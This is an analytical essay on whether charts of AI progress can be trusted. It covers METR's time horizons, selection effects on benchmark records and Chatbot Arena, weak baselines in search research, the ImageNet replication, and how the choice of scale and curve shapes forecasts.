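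The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress on this task, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1%, but that figure may include earlier, easier improvements, which would make the comparison unfair to the agents. The models' gains are tiny by the benchmark's usual standards, but the newer models did better than the older ones on a costly, open-ended task too.

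The November update also included work that only people can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

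This is what one would expect if automatic grading selects for what AI does well. But the evidence is thin, because METR's staff are specialists in evaluation, and many capable human researchers might also fail to design something METR would use.

Models are improving on these tasks as well. A year earlier, METR rated the models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar must be lower than actual usefulness, unless the two verdicts cover different models. Two such verdicts are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

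## Which models and scores are reported

Even when the tasks are well chosen, a chart can mislead if it includes only some of the results. Most charts of AI progress show the best score so far. Companies decide which models to release and which scores to publish, and researchers decide which older systems to compare a new one with. All of these choices can make progress look faster than it is, but only by a limited amount.

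### How luck raises a record

The record score on a benchmark can't fall. If the record is 70% and next month's models all score 60%, it stays at 70%. It can also rise when models aren't improving, because scores depend partly on luck and every new model is another chance at a lucky result.

If *n* equally good models take a test, and luck spreads their scores in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected best score, in standard deviations above the average, is

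E(n) = n ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. This is the simplest case of a formula that Cook gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For ten attempts it comes to 1.54, which matches a table from the University of Washington.

| Equally good attempts | Expected best score (standard deviations above average) | Gain over the row above |
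|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

Each row has ten times as many attempts as the one before but adds less to the record. Luck raises the record by 1.54 in the first ten attempts. Raising it by another 1.54 would take about 570 attempts in total, and a third gain of that size would take about 300,000.

With a constant number of attempts a year, selection alone makes the record rise quickly and then flatten, rather than follow a straight line. If every model's true score on a benchmark is 60%, luck has a standard deviation of three points, and 20 models come out each year, the expected record is 65.6% after one year, 66.5% after two and 67.5% after five. New records also become rare, because the hundredth attempt has only a 1% chance of beating the previous 99.

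Luck could explain little of the long trend in METR's chart. The time horizon doubled between ten and eleven times from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If one standard deviation of luck doubled or halved a measured horizon, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would appear to have a horizon about nine times (2^3.24) as long as the average model's, which is just over three doublings. METR had measured only 33 models by January 2026, and the highest-scoring of 33 would gain about two doublings from luck.

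When models are really improving, luck affects the slope even less. If ten similar models compete for each new record, luck raises every record by about 1.54 standard deviations, and the slope changes only if the number of competitors changes. An increase from ten competitors to 100 would add 0.97 standard deviations over the whole period, or about one of METR's doublings under the same assumption about luck. Subtracting that doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 6.8 months to 7.5.

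A chart of public records can also lag behind what AI can do, because companies have some models they haven't released, such as those in METR's study of Anthropic. This lag makes progress look slower than it is only if the lag grows.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

The number of attempts is hard to know if companies publish only the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which

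P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

where β is a model's strength. The site then rescales β into points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

Companies could test unreleased variants of a model on the site under code names, but the public leaderboard listed only released models. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta tested another 16 on tasks with images, which have a separate leaderboard.

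Singh and colleagues also prove that picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when luck isn't normally distributed. Let F(x) be the chance that one score is at most x. The chance that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N, and the expected best score exceeds the expected single score by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. The integral is therefore positive whenever N is at least 2 and scores vary at all.

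Singh and colleagues then tried it on the site, using models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They acknowledge that Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it competes on the leaderboard.

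LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the highest of many scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points from luck.

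The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and found large gains, but their paper reports about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

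The best of ten variants beats the average by 1.54 standard deviations, so the simulated 100-point gain needs a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck produced for the identical copies. Most of the gain must therefore come from differences in quality between variants, at least as the site's users judge it. As LMArena says, a company that finds and releases its best variant has improved its product. But a rival that could test only one variant would look worse, even if its models were better on average.

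Collecting new votes reduces the inflation from luck. If all votes count equally, a boost of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to under three after another 9,000 votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants privately, but Arena marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

The ranking also depends on which old models stay in the contest. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it. Meanwhile, the share of questions in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. A retired model keeps a score that it earned mostly on the older questions. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. This problem most affects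 comparisons between models from different years, which a progress chart depends on.

### Published gains that did not add up

Researchers can also make a field seem to progress by comparing new systems with weak older ones. In document search, they did this for years before anyone measured the overall effect.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) provides shared collections of documents and queries on which researchers test search systems. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of papers from two leading conferences. Dozens of the papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall. The baselines, the older systems chosen for comparison, were often worse than the median system in the original TREC competition.

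This can happen without fraud. Suppose ten teams start from the same old search engine, which scores 0.20. Each adds a different trick and reaches 0.22, so journals can publish ten gains of 10%. If the tricks were independent, combining them would raise the score to 0.20 × 1.1^10, or about 0.52. But if all ten exploit the same information, the combined system will score little more than 0.22, and a modern engine that already uses this information will gain nothing from them.

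In the companion paper *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 83 different test collections in 108 papers, because researchers kept selecting and recombining parts of 11 original ones. This made it hard for readers to notice when a new result was worse than an old one. Terrier, a free search engine, beat all but four of the results published on one collection since its release in 2005. Search did improve on one task, finding the main web pages about a topic, so the method could detect progress.

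The practice continued after it was criticized. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, reviewed 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that used the same TREC collection from 2004. In 60% of them, even the best result was below what a standard method achieves with its default settings. Only six papers beat the best system from the original competition, which had scored 0.333, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Yang and colleagues then added five neural ranking methods to a strong baseline, and only one produced a significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315.

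The finding of no progress at all was probably too strong. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) points out that the charts from 2009 mixed short queries with long ones, which give a search engine more information. Among short queries alone, several papers had beaten the best original scores, and on two collections most had. But the paper's own experiments confirmed the main worry, that a significant gain over a weak baseline is a poor guide to whether the same technique will improve a strong one. Sometimes the technique made the strong baseline worse.

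AI benchmarks are less vulnerable to this problem. Lin (2018) observed that researchers in language processing usually copy the table of earlier results and add their own, so reviewers would probably reject a hand-picked comparison. Progress charts also plot absolute scores, not gains over a baseline. A chart of record scores would have exposed the stall in document search, because the record on the 2004 collection did not rise for nine years while papers kept reporting improvements. Weak baselines are a bigger threat to claims such as "our method makes training 20% more efficient", which people sometimes add together to explain or forecast AI progress.

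The stall also ended abruptly with BERT, a language model from Google. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) says that "everything changed, nearly overnight". Lin had attacked the "neural hype" in the 2018 article and withdrew the criticism about a year later, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). The sceptics were right about the record they examined, but anyone who had predicted from it that the stall would continue would have been wrong within months.

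### New images for old models

Researchers who test many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the best can end up with one that suits those questions unusually well. If this explained most of the progress on a benchmark, scores should fall sharply on a new test of the same kind, and the newest models' scores should fall the most.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for image recognition. In ImageNet, the field's most important benchmark, a model must name the main object in a photograph. Researchers had competed on the same images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, had workers label them using the original instructions, and ran the old models on them.

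| Image model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Scores fell by 11 to 14 points. On an easier measure, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five guesses, the best model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point. But the ranking hardly changed, and newer models lost less than older ones. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images was about

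new = 1.11 × original − 20.2%

so a gain of ten points on the old test went with a gain of 11 on the new one.

Recht and colleagues therefore blame the drop mainly on slightly harder images. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. The old scores overstated how well the models could recognize images, but the improvement from one model to the next was real.

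The slope of 1.11 makes the result look a little stronger than it is. The same progress adds fewer points on the easier test because scores there are closer to the maximum. The capability index uses a logistic scale, which adjusts for this. On that scale, the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet is about 9% smaller on the new images, so about nine tenths of the measured progress carried over. Repeated use of the same test could explain the 9% difference, but so could a different spread of difficulty in the new test.

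This is good evidence that a decade of competition on one public test need not produce fake progress. It applies only partly to today's language models, which train on huge amounts of internet text and may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers. Seeing them would give a model far more information about the test than an image model gets from being tuned to a test set.

### Benchmarks that companies report

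Companies announcing a model choose which benchmark scores to report. They might train specifically for those benchmarks, or leave out the ones where the model scores poorly. Ho and colleagues used their capability index to look for signs of either practice.

The study called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever published a score on it, and "unreported" if none had. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified counted as optimised-for, while SimpleBench and GeoBench did not. The study used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine optimised-for benchmarks, which it compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

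Ho and colleagues then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. The two estimates are comparable only if they share a benchmark with a fixed difficulty and slope, called an anchor. They repeated the calculation with different anchors drawn from both groups, including each anchor in both groups, and averaged the results.

Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the pace of 0.69 units a year they found from April 2024. At their long-run pace of 0.55 units a year, it is slightly more than a fifth of a year's progress.

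To test whether chance could explain the difference, they randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor. On average, 22% of these divisions produced a difference at least as large (10% to 37%, depending on the anchor). The test therefore gave no statistically significant evidence that companies were training for the benchmarks they report or publishing only their best results.

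A test with 19 benchmarks can easily miss a moderate effect, however, and the two groups aren't cleanly separated, because a company can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it. Training on mathematics and coding problems may also raise scores in both groups without helping as much with ordinary work.

The method also can't detect special training unless some models benefit from it more than others, and adding more benchmarks wouldn't change this. Suppose special training makes every model perform as if it were half a unit more capable on the benchmarks it targets. Treating those benchmarks as half a unit easier would fit the scores equally well and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. If all the large companies do such training to the same extent, the method will therefore detect very little of it.

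Even if a gap of 0.12 units were real and had grown from nothing over two years, it would have added only 0.06 units a year to the trend, about a tenth of the long-run pace. Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and found a median pace of 0.54 units a year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64). So no small group of benchmarks produces the trend, though this check would not reveal a bias that all benchmarks share.

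The index also has a small selection effect. When a model has several scores from different test settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. With two equally good settings, this inflates the score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the random noise in scores. If newer models are tested in more settings, their scores are inflated more, which makes progress look slightly faster than it is.

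### Companies that choose their own computing budgets

Charts of scores don't show where the gains come from. Companies improve models partly by using more computing power and data, and partly by finding better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less of both. How much each contributes matters for forecasts, because spending on computing can't keep multiplying forever.

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated the pace of algorithmic progress from the published results of many language models. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that a selection effect may distort such estimates. Companies choose how much data and computing power to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. Outsiders see these amounts but not the quality of the algorithms that influenced them.

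Whitfill shows the problem in a simplified version with data alone:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year · Y − β · ε

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, and B is a constant. The last term, ε, measures how much better a company's algorithms are than the average for that year. The pace of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they leave it out, and their estimate is then biased in a direction that depends on a covariance:

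sign of the bias = −sign of Cov(ln D, ε)

If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the covariance is positive. The calculation then attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to data, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a company stay ahead with less data, the covariance is negative and the calculation overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible.

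The size of the bias follows from the same equation. Write *r* for the true pace, *g* for the yearly growth of ln D, *c* for the covariance, and V for the variation in ln D that the year doesn't explain. As long as *c* is greater than −V,

bias = −(r + g) · c / (V + c)

With invented values of r = 0.45, g = 1 and V = 1, a covariance of 0.2 reduces the estimated pace from 0.45 to 0.21, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.81.

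Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and years from the 2024 paper and a true pace of 45% a year. The estimated pace was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much algorithm quality varies between companies, which nobody knows.

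One comparison hints that selection inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the paper would have overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

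The later work by Ho and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the method. They estimated how quickly algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability:

| How they estimated the effect of computing power | Yearly reduction in computing power needed |
|---|---|
| Within three families of Llama models, each with one training recipe | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Across all models, ignoring release dates | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
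| Across all models, with release dates in the calculation | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

The first method comes closest to an experiment, because models in one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in size. The second credits computing power with gains from algorithms that improved over the same years, as Ho and colleagues point out. The third has the same structure as the calculation that Whitfill criticises. A negative covariance would explain its higher result, but the ranges overlap too much to confirm that.

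By the first method, better algorithms alone would raise the capability index by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with total progress of 0.55 units a year. If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, progress could continue at anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of its pace.

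## How the choice of scale and curve affects whether progress looks steady

The estimates of algorithmic progress all came from the same collection of scores, but they ranged from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year because their methods differed. Similarly, two choices made after testing affect whether progress looks steady on a chart of capability. These are what the vertical axis measures and what kind of curve to draw through the points.

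### One history on three scales

In an invented series of record-breaking models, capability rises by exactly 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' index, the pace they found for real models. Their formula converts each index value into a time horizon. The last column gives the models' scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2.

| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
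|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 minutes | 50% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 3 minutes | 75% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 24 minutes | 90% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 96% |

Progress is steady on the index. It accelerates when measured in minutes, with yearly gains of about 3, 21 and 157 minutes, and slows on the benchmark, with yearly gains of 25, 15 and 6 points. Yet the models rank in the same order on all three scales. A change of scale that preserves order is called monotone.

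Some monotone change of scale will straighten any record that keeps rising. If y(t) is the record at time t, let g(y) be the date on which the record reached y. Then

g(y(t)) = t

which is a straight line, however erratic the history was. So a straight line is evidence of steady progress only if people had some other reason to choose the scale, or if models that came out after they chose it stay on the line.

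One reason to prefer hours is that employers pay for work by the hour. But hours give odd results as a measure of capability. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Counted in hours, those two months brought as much progress as the whole earlier history of AI. That might fairly describe how much work one can hand over to a model, but few people would accept it as a description of how capable AI has become.

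Doublings are a more natural unit if human working times multiply as tasks get harder. A beginner who takes three times as long as an expert on a short task will probably also take several times as long on a long one, rather than a fixed number of extra minutes. The drawback is that measurements in doublings then depend as much on people as on AI.

The index has a different weakness, which is that its units depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but flattens out more slowly, would make the second gain more than four times the first. Benchmark scores alone can't show which curve is right, because each could fit them tolerably well.

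Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature and solved it by finding laws that take a simple form on one particular scale. AI has no such laws of capability yet. The best available substitute is a scale on which past trends predict how new models perform, and which agrees with independently built scales. By that standard, doublings and index units are better choices than hours or raw scores, though they are still not units of capability itself.

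### Did the tidy chart become famous because it was tidy?

When METR published its time-horizon paper in March 2025, some readers found the straight line suspicious. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out when few companies were competing to build large language models, while later models came from rich companies racing each other. The improvements also had different causes, such as larger models and step-by-step reasoning. Yet the horizon seemed to double every seven months throughout. One reader suggested that many people had tried to measure AI progress, that the measures without a neat trend went unpublished, and that METR had happened to find a neat one.

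How many measures would it take? The answer depends on how neat the line is. AI models improve on almost any test, so luck only has to explain why the pace was constant. Suppose that on a typical measure, each year's pace is equally likely to be slow, medium or fast. The chance that all six years from 2019 to 2025 have the same pace is

p = 3 × (1/3)⁶ = 1/243

and the number of independent measures needed for an even chance of finding at least one such line is

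n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 168

If readers would be impressed by a rougher regularity, with only two categories of pace, *p* is 1/32 and 22 measures are enough. A single team could produce that many without noticing, because five two-way choices, such as whether to use 50% or 80% success and whether to include very short tasks, give 32 versions of a chart. But these versions would be much alike, so they would offer fewer chances of a line that looks steady by luck than 32 separate measures would.

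The early part of METR's line is fairly rough. Another reader pointed out that GPT-3's horizon of about eight seconds could have been anywhere from 4 to 30 seconds without looking badly out of place. That range covers almost three doublings, or 20 months of progress at the original pace. Progress in 2024 was also about twice as fast as before. A few dozen measures, most since forgotten, could therefore have produced one line about this straight by luck, though nobody has shown that the forgotten ones existed.

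If a measure fits past models neatly by luck, there is no reason to expect it to fit later ones. If METR's line had been just the neatest of many, later models should have drifted above or below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original tasks. Doubling that every seven months gives 101 minutes for August 2025 and 137 minutes for November. GPT-5, released in August, reached 138 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 289.

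In January 2026, METR called the increase in time horizons during 2025 consistent with historical trends. That was reasonable for GPT-5, since METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, but Claude Opus 4.5 was already at the edge of that range. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, about four times the extrapolated figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

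The later models therefore support part of the original finding. Horizons kept growing exponentially. If the original pattern had come from a lucky choice of measure, there would have been no reason to expect it to continue. But horizons doubled faster than every seven months, so the original trend underestimated their growth.

### Twenty benchmarks that count as three

Other teams have since built time horizons in different ways. *Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do when they must answer without writing out any reasoning. The models' time horizon in this setting doubles about once a year. An exponential curve fits the data more naturally than a straight line or a hyperbola, and leaving out any one model or benchmark makes little difference. The doubling time ranges from 246 to 387 days across subjects, though some subjects have only a few benchmarks.

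*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how difficult each task is from which models succeed at it, then converts difficulty into human working time, which avoids timing people on every task. On this measure, the horizon doubles about every six months.

These results count against the idea that exponential growth is a quirk of METR's tasks. They give less support to any particular pace, since the doubling times of 12 months, six months and METR's latest 3.6 months are far apart. Some of the difference is expected, because *Think Fast* excludes written reasoning, which has probably driven many of the recent gains, and because the studies cover different periods. However, both teams worked after METR's chart was famous, and a team that tried the same idea and found no clean trend might not have written it up.

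Sceptics also object that related benchmarks don't count as separate evidence, so that twenty showing the same trend might be worth only about three. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of *n* measures have an average correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them is as informative as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.0. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand such benchmarks would be worth 3.3. The relevant errors are those that push many benchmarks the same way, such as a shared preference for tasks that a computer can grade. Nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.3 is not an extreme value for tests that concentrate on code and mathematics.

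The objection applies with more force to reanalyses of METR's data. METR has published the results of individual runs for two versions of its task set, and researchers sometimes compare the two as a check. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so one is not an independent replication of the other. When several statisticians analyse these data and all find exponential growth, they confirm METR's calculations without providing new evidence about AI.

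### Four curves through the same points

Reanalyses are more useful for finding out what the data can't show. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tried four shapes for the change in ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time; a quadratic curve and a power law, which could both bend upwards; and a saturating curve, which levelled off. Moss used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a range of plausible answers, and allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

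All four curves fitted the results from METR's enlarged task set about equally well. Their forecasts were very different:

| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month of work | 50% horizon reaches 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
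| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The brackets show 95% intervals, which Moss considers too narrow because the model treats human working times as exactly known. Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as a threshold for fully automated coding.

Two curves can nearly match over past data and still diverge soon afterwards. Let the number of doublings after *t* years be 3t on one curve and 2.1t + 0.3t² on another. Both start at zero and reach nine doublings after three years. In between, they are never more than 0.7 doublings apart, a factor of 1.6, which is within the usual uncertainty of a single horizon. After six years the gap is 5.4 doublings, a factor of 42.

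METR draws a straight line for a different reason. In its 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because the first half of one looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good argument against predicting when progress will slow, but it isn't evidence that progress won't slow.

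METR's test and Moss's result are compatible, because linear growth in hours was not one of Moss's four curves. Moss's straight line is linear in ability, which means hours grow exponentially. A METR researcher replied that the data going back to 2019 might narrow the choice. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, but the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

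The power law could have bent either way, but the data did not support growth slower than exponential. If ability rises in a straight line, Moss's estimate of the doubling time is 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months in November, just below that interval. This slightly favours the curves that bend upwards, but the new tasks make the comparison uncertain.

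### How the success curve moves the latest models

A time-horizon chart relies on two curves: an S-curve that turns each model's successes and failures into a horizon, and then a trend line through those horizons. In March 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry examined, for METR, how much the horizons depend on the S-curve.

Improving a model's record can lower its estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry edited the data so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where METR has few tasks to correct it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

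Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted unseen tasks used the same steepness for every model's curve. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that made the curves too flat and so inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

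Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, just as the highest scorer in an exam has probably been a little lucky. That inflates the horizons of models that can do the longest tasks.

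To estimate how much, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to no noise at all. Before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was large, and leaving out the tasks whose descriptions or solutions are public lowered the estimate further:

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
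|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 4.1 months |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.0 months |

The last column is a rough calculation from two models a year apart, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour in every row. It exaggerates the problem, because METR fits its line to many models, which limits the newest one's influence. Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is simply very good at the kind of task in the public set. Still, most of the plausible corrections lower the newest horizons and leave older ones alone, which would make the recent acceleration smaller. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time hardly changes, but used different corrections, which probably changed old and new horizons by similar factors.

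Even experts who agree about the goal get very different estimates of time horizons at 80% success. Moss put one recent model's 80% horizon at about five minutes, while METR put it at 42 minutes. Barry's Bayesian model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's for leading models. Moss first attributed the gap to METR ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, but withdrew that explanation after METR's researchers replied. Barry suspects that the treatment of expert guesses explains part of the disagreement. Moss calculates that even a tenfold error of this kind would move forecasts by only about a year, because it would shift the whole trend line without changing its slope.

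### Minutes that don't measure difficulty

All these methods assume that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating the logarithm of human time to AI difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

In METR's collection, the average difficulty of tasks for AI models rose fairly evenly over most of the range of task lengths, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. This is why a tenfold rise in the horizon is so much easier in that range than above it.

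Fithian and Nguyen checked the spline by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on others. The spline did better than the best version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

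This hardly bends METR's line. Fithian and Nguyen also calculated an ability score for each model, based on which tasks it solves and how difficult those are, without converting the result into minutes. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's method uses a model's results on every task, so one flat stretch has little influence.

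METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, but its units of human time are misleading in the middle of the range. The exponential trend in time horizons, which Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute, corresponds to a straight line in ability. But they warn that nothing guarantees the same relationship between task length and difficulty for longer tasks. If month-long tasks were barely harder than week-long ones, horizons would shoot up with little improvement in the models, whereas if they were much harder, horizons would stall even as the models kept improving.

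### One steady pace or two

One way to test whether progress has sped up is to compare how well different curves predict data not used to fit them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves and four measures, using data starting mostly from 2023. It fitted each curve to the early models, recorded the curve's prediction errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

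For three of the measures (the capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate straight lines gave the best predictions. One line was for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step, and the other was for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or keeps rising.

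The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for such conditions, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the calculation with values filled in between releases and reached the same conclusions. The two-line curve had the advantage of hindsight, which no forecaster had in 2023, because people thought of dividing the models this way after seeing reasoning models succeed.

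A sudden change of pace is less dependent on the scale than a gradual one. If *g* is a smooth change of scale, the speed on the new scale is

d g(y) / dt = g′(y) · dy/dt

A gentle bend in a progress curve can disappear when the scale changes, but a sudden doubling of speed remains a doubling on every smooth scale if the level y doesn't jump at the same time. Changing the scale from y to g(y) multiplies speed by g′(y), which is the same just before and just after the break and so cancels in the ratio of the two speeds. This doesn't fully apply to Epoch AI's result, because reasoning models also jumped to a higher level, where g′ may differ.

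The scale itself can also distort the trend. Many benchmarks for multi-step reasoning came out at about the same time as reasoning models, and METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If the newer benchmarks and longer tasks separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow for, steady improvement would appear to speed up on both measures. The flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found probably doesn't explain the speed-up, since it would make horizons grow faster while models crossed it and slower afterwards.

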